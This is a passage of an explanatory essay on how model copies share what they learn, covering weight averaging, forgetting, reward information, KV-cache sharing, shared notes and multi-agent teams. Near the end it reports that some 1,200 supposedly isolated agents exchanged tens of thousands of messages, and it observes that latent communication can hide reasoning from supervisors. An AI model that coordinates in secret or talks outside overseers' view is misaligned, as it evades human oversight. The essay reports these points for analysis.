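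Averaging can settle the conflicting signals that also worry him, but the result may suit neither user. If half of Cursor's customers like a kind of suggestion and the other half reject it, p is 0.5 and the model shows it to everyone. The model can do better only if something in its context distinguishes the two groups. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. These would reduce such conflicts, but fewer copies would share what they learn.

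Cursor's case shows that a company can train new weights on its users' interactions within hours and give them to all its users. This is close to what Hinton describes in one respect, because it doesn't matter mathematically whether each copy computes its own weight change or sends its data to a central trainer. However, the sharing is far from instant and doesn't pass on everything a copy encounters. The method changes how likely the model is to do certain things across millions of interactions, so one user's discovery has little effect. It also relies on quick, clear reactions, which most work outside programming doesn't produce. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a rare disease may not find out for weeks whether the answer was right, and may never tell the company.

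### Learning without forgetting

A model that keeps training on new data may lose abilities it had before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even when the model has enough capacity for both the old abilities and the new ones. For example, suppose a network with two inputs and two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. For task A, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the correct output is 2. For task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 0.

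| Training | Weights | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, then B | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, then B and A in turn | 0, 2 | 2 | 0 |

Training on B lowers the first weight, which also affects the output on A, and nothing in that training raises the second weight to compensate. Mixing in old examples, which is called replay, solves the problem here. So does allowing only changes that leave the output on A unchanged. Starting from 1, 1, the program could then only lower one weight and raise the other by the same amount, and it would reach 0, 2 without seeing A again.

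Both ideas are decades old or nearly so, and researchers are still adapting them to language models. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of work up to early 2026, sorts the methods by whether new knowledge conflicts with the old, stays separate from it or merges with it. Keeping new and old knowledge separate, for instance with a different LoRA add-on for each task, protects old skills well. But it leaves less opportunity for learning one task to improve performance on others, and the software needs a way to choose the right add-on.

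Each approach has drawbacks that grow with the size of the model. Replay takes extra computing and requires the developer to keep suitable old data, which may be difficult if the data came from customers. Protecting old outputs gets harder as the number of skills increases, because each skill rules out more of the possible changes. *NADS* (2026), which tries to limit forgetting by selecting the fine-tuning data, appeared as recently as October 2026, so researchers evidently don't regard the problem as solved.

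Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than other fine-tuning. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on adapting models with less forgetting, cites a 2026 conference paper, "RL's Razor", that argues this for online reinforcement learning. The claim is plausible because the model trains on text it has written itself, so the updates mostly shift probabilities among things it already does, while training on someone else's text can force much larger changes. If the claim is right, Cursor has chosen a relatively safe method. Its new data also resemble the old, since people keep asking for help with code, and its tests can catch a decline before release.

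A general chatbot would be a harder case because its developer would need tests for everything people use it for, from tax advice to Portuguese poetry, and would have to repeat them for every update. Even a model with good scores might be damaged. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites work on "hidden forgetting" in models that handle several types of data, where the model remains accurate but no longer properly bases its answers on the material it is given.

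Some researchers avoid the problem by adapting the software around a model instead of its weights, as in *Harness Continual Learning* (2026). An operator can inspect or undo such changes much more easily than changes to billions of weights.

### Bits moved and bits learned

Hinton's point that a reward carries much less information than a right answer applies strongly to language models. An episode (one complete attempt at a task) may run to thousands of tokens, but often earns only a single score for success or failure. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that such an episode supplies about one bit. One of the company's maths experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each:

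10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

That is 40 kilobytes for the whole run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes, which makes 5.3 million bits or about 0.7 megabytes. These amounts are tiny compared with the data that operators send between copies:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| All the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at 8 bits each | 8.8 trillion |
| The changes between two neighbouring checkpoints of such a model | 174 billion |
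| A day of Tab requests, at no more than one bit each | 400 million |
| All the rewards in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training | 5.3 million |
| All the rewards in the maths experiment | 320,000 |

The figures come from different models, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much. One update for a trillion-parameter model takes about 33,000 times as many bits as all the rewards that DeepSeek-R1-Zero received.

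One bit is close to the most that a pass-or-fail score can supply. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the score is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. A model that nearly always fails learns little from another failure. Copies learn fastest on tasks they can do about half the time. To keep them learning, a developer has to find harder tasks as they improve.

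Since reinforcement learning supplies so little information by this estimate, Thinking Machines predicted that a very small LoRA add-on would have enough room for it. The smallest possible add-on for Llama 3.1 8B, at rank 1, has 3 million weights, nearly ten times the number of bits in the maths experiment. Training it worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's own weights. At 16 bits per weight, the add-on takes up 6 megabytes and the full model 16 gigabytes. A server can also keep many such add-ons in memory and use them all with one copy of the original weights. On very large collections of text, however, Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned less efficiently than full training once the data exceeded the add-on's capacity.

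The estimate counts only the reward. The weight change also depends on the question and on anything a tool returned during the attempt, which may contain information about the world. A more detailed score would also supply more than one bit. Still, the rewards supply little information compared with ordinary text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses rough figures for GPT-4's size and training data to estimate that the model has about 3 bits of capacity per training token. At that rate, all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards correspond to about 1.8 million tokens, or about fifteen novels.

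*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle of how so few bits can improve a model so much. Part of the answer is probably that the model already contains most of what it needs. Twenty bits can single out one behaviour from a million, so a few rewards may be enough to get a model to check its work more often if it can already do so, though they couldn't teach it a language it had never seen.

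More copies can collect more rewards at once, which helps when a computer can mark the attempts. When the rewards come from people, the number of users limits how many can be collected. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become less frequent as Composer takes on longer tasks and users return only every few hours, though each judgement should then be clearer. Rewards are a very inefficient way to pass on a specific fact that one copy has found. A sentence stating the cause of a factory fault contains about 100 bits, and at least 100 pass-or-fail scores would be needed to supply that much information.

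## Copies that share working memory and notes instead of weights

When an instance finds the cause of a factory fault, the finding is in its context hours or months before training could put it into the weights. Other copies can get the finding without waiting for training if the operator copies the instance's working memory (its context and KV cache) or if the instance writes the finding where they can read it.

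### Starting ten instances from one cache

As a language model reads, each of its layers computes a key and a value for every token, and the software stores them in a cache. To choose the next token, the model compares a query from the latest token with all the stored keys, and the matches determine how much of each stored value it uses. *DéjàVu* (2024), a paper on moving these caches between machines, explains that the software adds each new token's keys and values to the end of the cache. Earlier entries don't change, because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it.

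An operator can fork an instance by copying its cache. Suppose an instance has read 40,000 tokens of a factory's code and logs. The operator can start ten instances from the copied cache and ask one to check the sensors, another to check the clock, and so on. They need no briefing, because each has everything the original had read and written before the split. After the split, each instance adds entries only to its own cache, so its findings don't reach the others.

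Qwen3 8B has 36 layers, each of which stores 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value. At 16 bits per number, one token takes

36 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes

or 144 kibibytes, the figure that Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) give in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*. The cache for 40,000 tokens takes 5.9 gigabytes, more than a third as much as the model's weights. A 400-gigabit link could copy it in about an eighth of a second. Ten instances on one server can also share a single copy of it. If each then writes 2,000 tokens, the server stores 60,000 entries instead of 420,000.

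### Why two caches don't add up

Merging the ten caches back into one is much harder. Averaging works for weight changes because each weight has the same function in every copy. But entry 40,001 might belong to the word "sensor" in one cache and to "clock" in another, so averaging the two entries would produce one that represents neither word.

Putting one cache after the other makes more sense, but the second cache's entries then have the wrong positions. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that grows with the position. If each instance has added 2,000 entries and the second's are placed after the first's, the software has to rotate the second's new keys by the angle for another 2,000 positions. *Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction of this kind.

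Even with correct positions, joined caches can lack information that one instance would have stored if it had read both texts. Suppose the first text names the pump in hall 3 Berta, and the second reports that Berta failed on Tuesday. A model that reads both in order can store in its entries for "failed" that a pump failed. An instance that has read only the second text can't, and joining the caches doesn't change its entries. *CacheBlend* (2024) describes a wrong answer that arose this way from two texts about players' statistics, but reports that joining works when the texts are largely unrelated. *CacheClip* (2025) adds that models give a lot of attention to the first tokens of any text, regardless of their content. A joined cache contains several such beginnings, a pattern that was absent from the model's training.

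Developers can recompute the cache entries that joining affects most, or fine-tune the model to work with joined caches. *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?* (2026) found that doing both worked better than either alone, but was still less accurate than processing the whole text again.

These problems limit a claim in Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which speculates about companies staffed by AI. He considers "shooting lossless latent representations to an exact copy of you" a very efficient way to communicate and expects it to cause almost no miscommunication. He is right about a fork, where the new instance has no context of its own. When both instances already have their own context, the combined context can be faulty even if the transfer is exact.

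### Cache-to-Cache

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, passed information between the caches of two different models. Both models read the same question. For each layer, a small trained network called a fuser takes the receiving model's cache and the sending model's cache and computes a correction, which the software adds to the receiver's cache:

new cache = receiver's cache + fuser(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

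The two models may divide text into different tokens and have different numbers of layers. The software therefore matches each of the receiver's tokens to the sender's token that covers most of the same text, and pairs the layers from the last one backwards. A trained switch in each layer turns the correction on or off. Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 examples and left both models unchanged.

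The receiver was Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model. In the text version, the sender wrote a short analysis of the question for the receiver to read. The table gives average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests:

| Sender | Receiver alone | With text | With cache | Speed compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37.0% | 42.6% | 48.0% | 3.5 times as fast |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.0% | 42.4% | 46.6% | 1.5 times |
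| Qwen3 4B, without instruction training | 37.0% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 14.4 times |

Almost all the time saved comes from the sender not having to write text. On one test with the first sender, the text version took 1,596 milliseconds, of which the sender spent 1,312 writing about 80 tokens. The cache version took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the fuser. The 14-fold gain in the last row is unusual because that sender tended to write far too much instead of following its instructions.

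Fu and colleagues also tried replacing the sender with a second copy of the receiver. Both copies had read the same question, so the second cache contained almost nothing new. Accuracy still rose to 46.4%, compared with 42.6% for text from a different model and 41.5% for fine-tuning the receiver without any sender. Most of the cache method's lead over text therefore seems to come from the fuser's training and extra computation, which the text version didn't have. The different model's knowledge added about 1.5 points.

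The receiver also needed its own cache. When the researchers replaced it with a converted version of the sender's cache, accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

In these tests the receiver had read the same text as the sender, so the sender had no new information to pass on. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trained a similar connection for receivers that had not seen the sender's text. That connection beat both written messages and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 models.

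### Exchange between copies of one model

Copies with the same weights don't need a fuser, since a given pattern of numbers has the same meaning in each. Jin and colleagues limited their experiments to such copies for this reason. The exchange is worthwhile because the copies have read or worked out different things.

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had copies work in sequence as agents, each doing part of a larger task. Each agent reasons by feeding the output of its last layer back in as its next input. After several dozen of these "latent steps", it passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes text. This method was about four times as fast as having the agents write to each other, and on average 2.8% more accurate, or 4.6% when several agents reported to one.

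The accuracy gains are uneven. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% with either method. The larger gains on such competitions were 3.3 or 3.4 points, or one problem out of 30. Zou and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions, a latent step in this model can be as expressive as about 377 tokens of text, but the results don't suggest that the agents used nearly that much capacity.

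Jin and colleagues report that a model is also less easily distracted when it receives context as a cache rather than as text. They gave a model part of a correct solution to a maths problem, mixed with ten sentences from unrelated problems. It finished the problem correctly 47% of the time when it received this as text and 93% when it received it as a cache. This is surprising because the method relies on a model responding to a cache about as it would to the text it came from, so the two versions should have scored about the same. Some other difference in the setup may explain part of the gap.

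Whole caches quickly become too large to exchange. Rossi and colleagues tested questions that need facts from several pages, such as how high the highest point is in each of the five biggest American states. Three copies of Qwen3 8B each read different Wikipedia pages, at least 40,000 tokens per copy, and a fourth had to answer. The three caches together would take about 18 gigabytes, and on every question they left the fourth copy too little room in its context to write an answer. The researchers' method, CacheBack, sends only what the question calls for:

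1. Each reader finishes processing its pages.
2. The receiver sends each reader the question.
3. The reader runs the question against its cache and measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to each earlier token. A token that matters to one part of the question gets extra credit, because a simple average would hide it.
4. The reader sends the highest-scoring tokens, here a quarter of the total, and the receiver answers from them.

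The receiver got 55.3% of the questions fully right, compared with 40.7% when the readers wrote reports. The median time fell from 612 to 192 seconds, which includes waiting time because the researchers submitted 50 questions at once. The 55.3% is the best result from several compression levels tested on the same 50 questions, so it is probably somewhat high. At a higher compression level, accuracy fell from 46% to 23% when the researchers selected tokens using an irrelevant question instead of the real one.

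CacheBack sends one row of numbers per selected token, which is about 18 times smaller than the token's cache entries, and the receiver computes its own keys and values from it. For tokens from the pages, a reader could send ordinary token numbers instead, which would make the messages another 75 times smaller. The messages are therefore largely word-for-word excerpts. Much of the advantage over written reports may come from quoting the evidence instead of summarising it. Quoting is also faster because the reader doesn't have to write anything.

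### Lessons in a common folder

Any instances can share written notes, even if their weights differ. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents answered questions and shared their successful attempts and the rules they had drawn from them. After 50 questions each, or 500 in total, their success rate was 62%. An agent working alone needed all 500 questions to reach the same rate. Hinton's copies divide up learning in the same way, but these agents did it without changing their weights.

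*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the harder task of speeding up a program that took 147,734 steps on a simulated chip. The best known solution took 1,363. The agents worked separately but shared a folder with separate parts for notes, reusable procedures, and every program they had tried, along with its score. Reminders prompted the agents to write down what they had learned and to tidy the notes.

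A single agent got the program down to 1,350 steps with notes and procedures, but only to 1,601 without them. Four agents sharing a folder reached 1,103, though they made 596 attempts to the single agent's 56. About 36% of the four agents' attempts started from another agent's program, and 17% of these set a new record. Judging from the figures, about 5% of the other attempts did. This doesn't prove that borrowing caused the difference, because agents chose which programs to borrow.

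The notes recorded conclusions, such as which part of the chip was limiting the speed. In a second task, packing shapes into a small space, agents also kept a folder of approaches that had never worked. Notes on failed approaches help other agents avoid repeating them, but don't show whether the idea was bad or the attempt was careless. The full programs in the folder made up for some of what the notes left out.

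Leaving one step out of a shared history can make agents much less likely to succeed. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents received the history of an earlier task with software that had since changed. When the history included a final check that the software had stored the result, 84% of the agents made the same check and 88% succeeded. When it ended with "Done" instead, 17% checked and 58% succeeded. When the agents had done the earlier task themselves, only 46% succeeded. Notes last as long as somebody keeps the file, but they can become wrong even if nobody edits them.

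Shared notes can also hurt performance when nobody checks them. In one setup in *CoMem* (2026), agents succeeded on 67.8% of planning tasks without memory but 59.5% with a standard shared memory. *CoMem* attributes such losses to unverified records piling up and to agents becoming too alike. Its method keeps each agent's notes private until they have proved useful. In another setup, this method raised success on household tasks from 79.9% to 89.6%.

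An agent also has to look at the notes at the right time. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), pairs of agents could complete a joint task only if they shared a store of notes. Every agent that depended on its partner looked in the store at the start, when it was still empty. When the instructions included a sentence about checking again, 99 of 100 agents running GPT-6 Astra checked the store after their partner had written to it, compared with none when that sentence was left out.

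Agents can exchange discoveries on a large scale without anyone planning it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for METR, which evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. The agents shared their discoveries in writing, without averaging weights or joining caches.

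### Weights, caches and text compared

The sizes below are for Qwen3 8B.

| | Weights | KV cache | Written notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Blends what many examples taught; may lose a fact that occurred once | Exact for a fork; incomplete when two caches are joined | Keeps what the writer included |
| Size | About 16 gigabytes | 144 kibibytes per token | A few bytes per token |
| Cost to the receiver | None beyond running the model | Memory and room in the context | Reading time and room in the context |
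| Durability | Until further training changes them | Until the weights change | As long as the file exists, though the content can become outdated |
| Readable to people | No | No | Yes |

A cache lasts the shortest time because it works only with the weights that produced it. When Cursor releases a new version of Composer after five hours of training, the old version's caches no longer match it, so it has to process the text again. The new version can still use notes, and so can another company's model. But notes take up part of the context of every instance that uses them, while a skill in the weights takes up none.

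Whether agents share caches or text also affects how well people can supervise them. Zou and colleagues built a debugging mode that converts latent steps into text, but the text may not contain everything that influenced the next agent. Patel is enthusiastic about direct exchange, but he suggests in a footnote that AI firms may want to keep communicating in separate tokens, because compressing a message forces the sender to work out what matters. The tokens would not have to be words that people understand.

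## Many copies working on one problem

The four agents that shared a folder in the *CORAL* experiment did better than a single agent, but they also made more than ten times as many attempts, so some of their advantage may have come from trying more often rather than from sharing. To see what a thousand copies can do that one can't, it helps to start with copies that all try the same problem without communicating.

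### What repeated attempts achieve

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time. But a model that solves 10% of problems doesn't necessarily have a 10% chance on each. It might always solve the same tenth of them and never the rest, and then extra copies add nothing:

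| Copies | Solved, if each copy has a 10% chance on every problem | Solved, if every copy can do only the same tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 10% |

Real models fall between these extremes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a DeepSeek programming model try repeatedly to fix real software faults from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. It fixed 15.9% of the faults when given one attempt at each, and 56% when given 250 attempts and only one had to succeed. If the model had had a 15.9% chance on every fault, it would have fixed 58% within five attempts and practically all of them within 250, so its chance on many faults must have been far lower. On several tasks, the share of problems solved rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in attempts. A steady rise of this kind from 15.9% to 56% would mean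 about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase.

A single instance could fix as many faults by making the 250 attempts one after another, but 250 copies working in parallel can finish in the time one attempt takes.

### Recognising the right answer

A correct answer among a thousand is useful only if somebody can tell which one it is. A computer can often check each attempt at a program or formal proof, and Brown and colleagues found that when this is possible, more attempts directly improve results. For most other questions, the usual method is to take the most common answer.

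Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a review of research on agent teams, averages an earlier study's results over 14 combinations of model and test. A single run was right 67.0% of the time, and a vote among five was right 74.7% of the time. But if each copy has a 30% chance of giving the right answer to a question and a 50% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, a vote among a thousand copies will almost certainly be wrong, even though about 300 of them have the right answer.

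*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results from 15 different models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, and the paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer but can't pick it out. But the 98.4% is weak evidence of knowledge, because if 15 people guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time.

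### How alike the answers are

Copies of one model have the same knowledge and gaps. Apart from small numerical differences between runs, two copies with the same context differ only in their random choices among likely tokens. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much variety these choices produce. They gave 100 requests with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time, to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. The paper reports 25 of the models in detail. The researchers used another program to turn each answer into a vector representing its meaning, then computed the cosine similarity of each pair of answers.

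For 79% of the pairs of model and request, the average similarity between the model's answers exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These scores exaggerate how repetitive the ideas are, because much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the measurement with 15 newer models and found almost the same average for answers from one model, 0.805. But two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, for example when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Answers to unrelated requests score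 only about 0.11.

Counting the ideas avoids this problem and still shows a strong tendency to repeat. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, and in 90.2% of 2,150 from the earlier study's models. The rest included dozens of other comparisons, such as a glacier, a candle and a pickpocket. At the lower rate, a thousand copies would produce about 800 river metaphors along with some unusual ideas. Nobody has properly measured how often people would choose a river, which has been a common metaphor for time since ancient Greece.

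Shared mistakes matter more than shared metaphors when the copies have to find a correct answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. They used one dataset with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and another with 349 models and 12,032 questions.

| Dataset | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
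|---|---|---|
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying design, and between more accurate models. Two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. The comparison with random choice somewhat exaggerates how similar the models' errors are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people might also agree on them. A mistake in the answer key would also exaggerate the similarity, especially between accurate models, which would appear to share an error. Even so, copies of a single model probably share more of their mistakes than most pairs in these data.

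A standard formula from statistics gives an idea of the cost. If the errors of k copies have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging the copies' estimates is as good as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent estimators. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two, and adding another million would hardly help. The formula doesn't apply to problems where a computer can check every attempt, because there one unusual success is enough.

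### Teams on six kinds of task

Copies can also divide a problem and talk to one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly by researchers at Google and MIT, compared single agents with teams that had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. It covered 260 configurations and, on most of the tasks, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In "independent" teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their results without comparing them. In "centralised" teams, one agent gave out the work and checked it. In "decentralised" teams, the agents debated and then agreed on an answer. A fourth type combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents.

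The table shows the average success rates for the single agent and the first three types of team. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes reported in the study.

| Task | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
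| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | – |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

There was a large gain only in financial analysis, where the centralised team did 80.8% better than one agent in relative terms. The work divides naturally, so one agent could study a company's official filings while others read the news and assessed the effects on its operations. A single agent had to do these things in turn and didn't get as far with each.

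In Minecraft, a video game in which players make objects from raw materials, every kind of team did much worse than a single agent. A single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, laying out the stone and crafting it. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. Each step in such a task depends on the previous one, so the team used up its budget on messages without saving any work.

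Coordination was expensive everywhere. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Independent teams took 58% more turns, decentralised teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more, and the teams that combined both methods 515% more. Since the total budget was fixed, each turn had to be shorter. Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of turns T in a team of n agents:

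T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Under the study's formula, doubling a large team would multiply the turns by about 3.3, and a thousand agents would need about 400,000 turns, or 400 each. The formula can't reliably predict how a thousand agents would behave, since the study tested no team larger than nine and the number of turns also depends on how a team is organised. But turns could plausibly grow faster than team size, because each agent in a larger team has more colleagues to exchange messages with. Among the teams tested, those using the weaker of two Gemini models did best with seven agents, and debating teams using the stronger one did best with fewer.

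The researchers also found that teams seldom helped when one agent alone already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes it as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. That caution is justified because debate improved office work even though single agents scored 62.9%, and the two tasks that supported the rule had only 20 problems per configuration. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also date from 2025. Newer models will exceed 45% on more of these tasks, but people will also give them harder ones, where a team might still help.

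Other comparisons that account for computing budgets also show that teams often have no advantage. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), single agents matched or beat teams across three model families on questions that require several facts. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) gave a team with three specialised roles two to three times as much computing as a single agent, and both scored 73.9%. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined 123 published comparisons in which a team had beaten a single run. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with repeated sampling from one model.

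Agents that split a programming job seem to do particularly badly. *CooperBench* (2026) found that cooperating agents performed much worse than one agent doing the whole job. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

### Making copies differ

An operator doesn't have to run a thousand copies under identical conditions. Each copy can have its own instructions, tools, documents or further training, and this might make their mistakes less alike. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested two of these options with small Qwen, Llama and Mistral models on seven sets of questions. Some teams used one model throughout, while others mixed all three. Some gave every agent the same instructions,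 while others gave each one a different persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. These are the results for teams that voted:

| Team | Best accuracy at any size | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 65.5% | 16 |
| One model, different personas | 66.0% | 8 |
| Different models, no personas | 71.5% | 4 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 2 |

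Yang and colleagues stress the last row, in which two different agents did slightly better than 16 identical ones. The second row is more relevant to copies of one model. Different personas let half as many copies reach the same accuracy, but raised the best result by only half a point. Using different models helped much more, though part of that gain may come from including the best of the three models, since the scores for one model are averages over all three.

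Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four agents, and mixed teams at about eight. The study also estimates how many separate sources of information a team's answers are equivalent to. On a set of school science questions, the estimate was 1.2 for identical voters and only 1.5 for the most varied teams. The estimate relies on the same kind of similarity score as the Hivemind study, so it probably understates how much the answers differed.

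Different instructions have a clearer effect on open-ended requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unexpected imagery or told models to avoid the obvious metaphor, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase, and the researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

Mixing models can also make a team worse, and a different opinion helps little if it is usually wrong. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, and those that debated gained only 2 points.

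Giving copies different information is more promising than giving them different personas. The financial agents each studied different material, and the copies in the CacheBack experiment read separate Wikipedia pages. Further training can create larger differences, as it did for Cohere's six specialists, but each specialist costs money to train. Merging the specialists gives every copy most of their skills, but the developer again has a thousand copies that are likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

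### When sharing removes the differences

Copies that share everything become more alike, and extra copies were useful because they differed. Sharing therefore has a drawback as well as the advantage in Hinton's argument. The study that found 67.0% accuracy for one run and 74.7% for a vote also tested debate. Five agents answered each question, discussed it and answered again, and the debate's result was right 71.5% of the time. The vote used the same five agents' answers from before the discussion, so they would have done about 3 points better by voting without it.

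A simple model from *PACE* shows how a discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. If these probabilities stay constant, accuracy moves towards

a / (a + b)

If each round of debate corrects a fraction a = 0.2 of the agents that are wrong and misleads a fraction b = 0.1 of those that are right, it raises accuracy when initial accuracy is below a/(a + b) = 67% and lowers it when initial accuracy is higher. For example, if half the agents are right at first, one round raises accuracy to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%. If 80% are right, one round lowers it to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 76%. This fits the finding that teams are less useful when a single agent already succeeds often.

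*PACE* also proves that discussion cannot add information about the answer when every agent has the same evidence. Discussion may still help by giving the agents more time to think, but repeated attempts do that too. For messages to add information, the agents must know different things. Suppose three agents each hold one hidden digit, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the sum is odd. Two agents who share their digits can still only guess, but all three together can answer with certainty. Once all three have shared, further messages add no information because everyone knows the same digits.

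Having different evidence helps agents only if they can combine it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the clues to a problem among agents that used a publicly available model, the agents debated and chose the right answer less often than they would have by guessing among the four options. CacheBack's advantage over written reports suggests that it may also matter whether agents pass on evidence or only their conclusions.

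Kim and colleagues looked for the best balance between agreement and variety. Teams whose members produced very similar work succeeded slightly less often, but the correlation was only −0.136. That accounts for less than 2% of the variation in success, so it is little help in deciding how much a particular team should share.

The conflict is much less serious in data-parallel training, where each copy receives new examples at every step and so always has something new to share. Copies working on one fixed problem aren't given new examples, so after an exchange they can learn different things only by trying different approaches or making different observations.

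The order of work therefore matters. If ten copies each pursue their own plan, and each plan has an independent 10% chance of working, the team has a 65% chance of success. If the first copy writes a confident note and the other nine adopt its plan, the chance falls to 10%, even though all ten are still working. A note reporting that the first plan failed a test is much safer to share, because the other nine can continue with their own plans.

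## The automated firm and other forecasts that rest on copying

If an AI model could do any job that a person can do, a company could train one excellent worker and copy it a million times. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines such a company in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu and published on 31 January 2025. He was 25% confident that it roughly describes how such firms will work. He thinks people who expect human-level AI pay too much attention to how clever one model will be and too little to what many copies could do together.

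### A company made of copies

Companies today spend years finding and training skilled people. In Patel's forecast, Google could run a million AI software engineers with the skill and judgement of Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its best-known engineers. It could spend far more on training such a worker than anyone spends on training a person, because it could spread the cost over thousands of copies. It could also copy a whole team whose members work well together.

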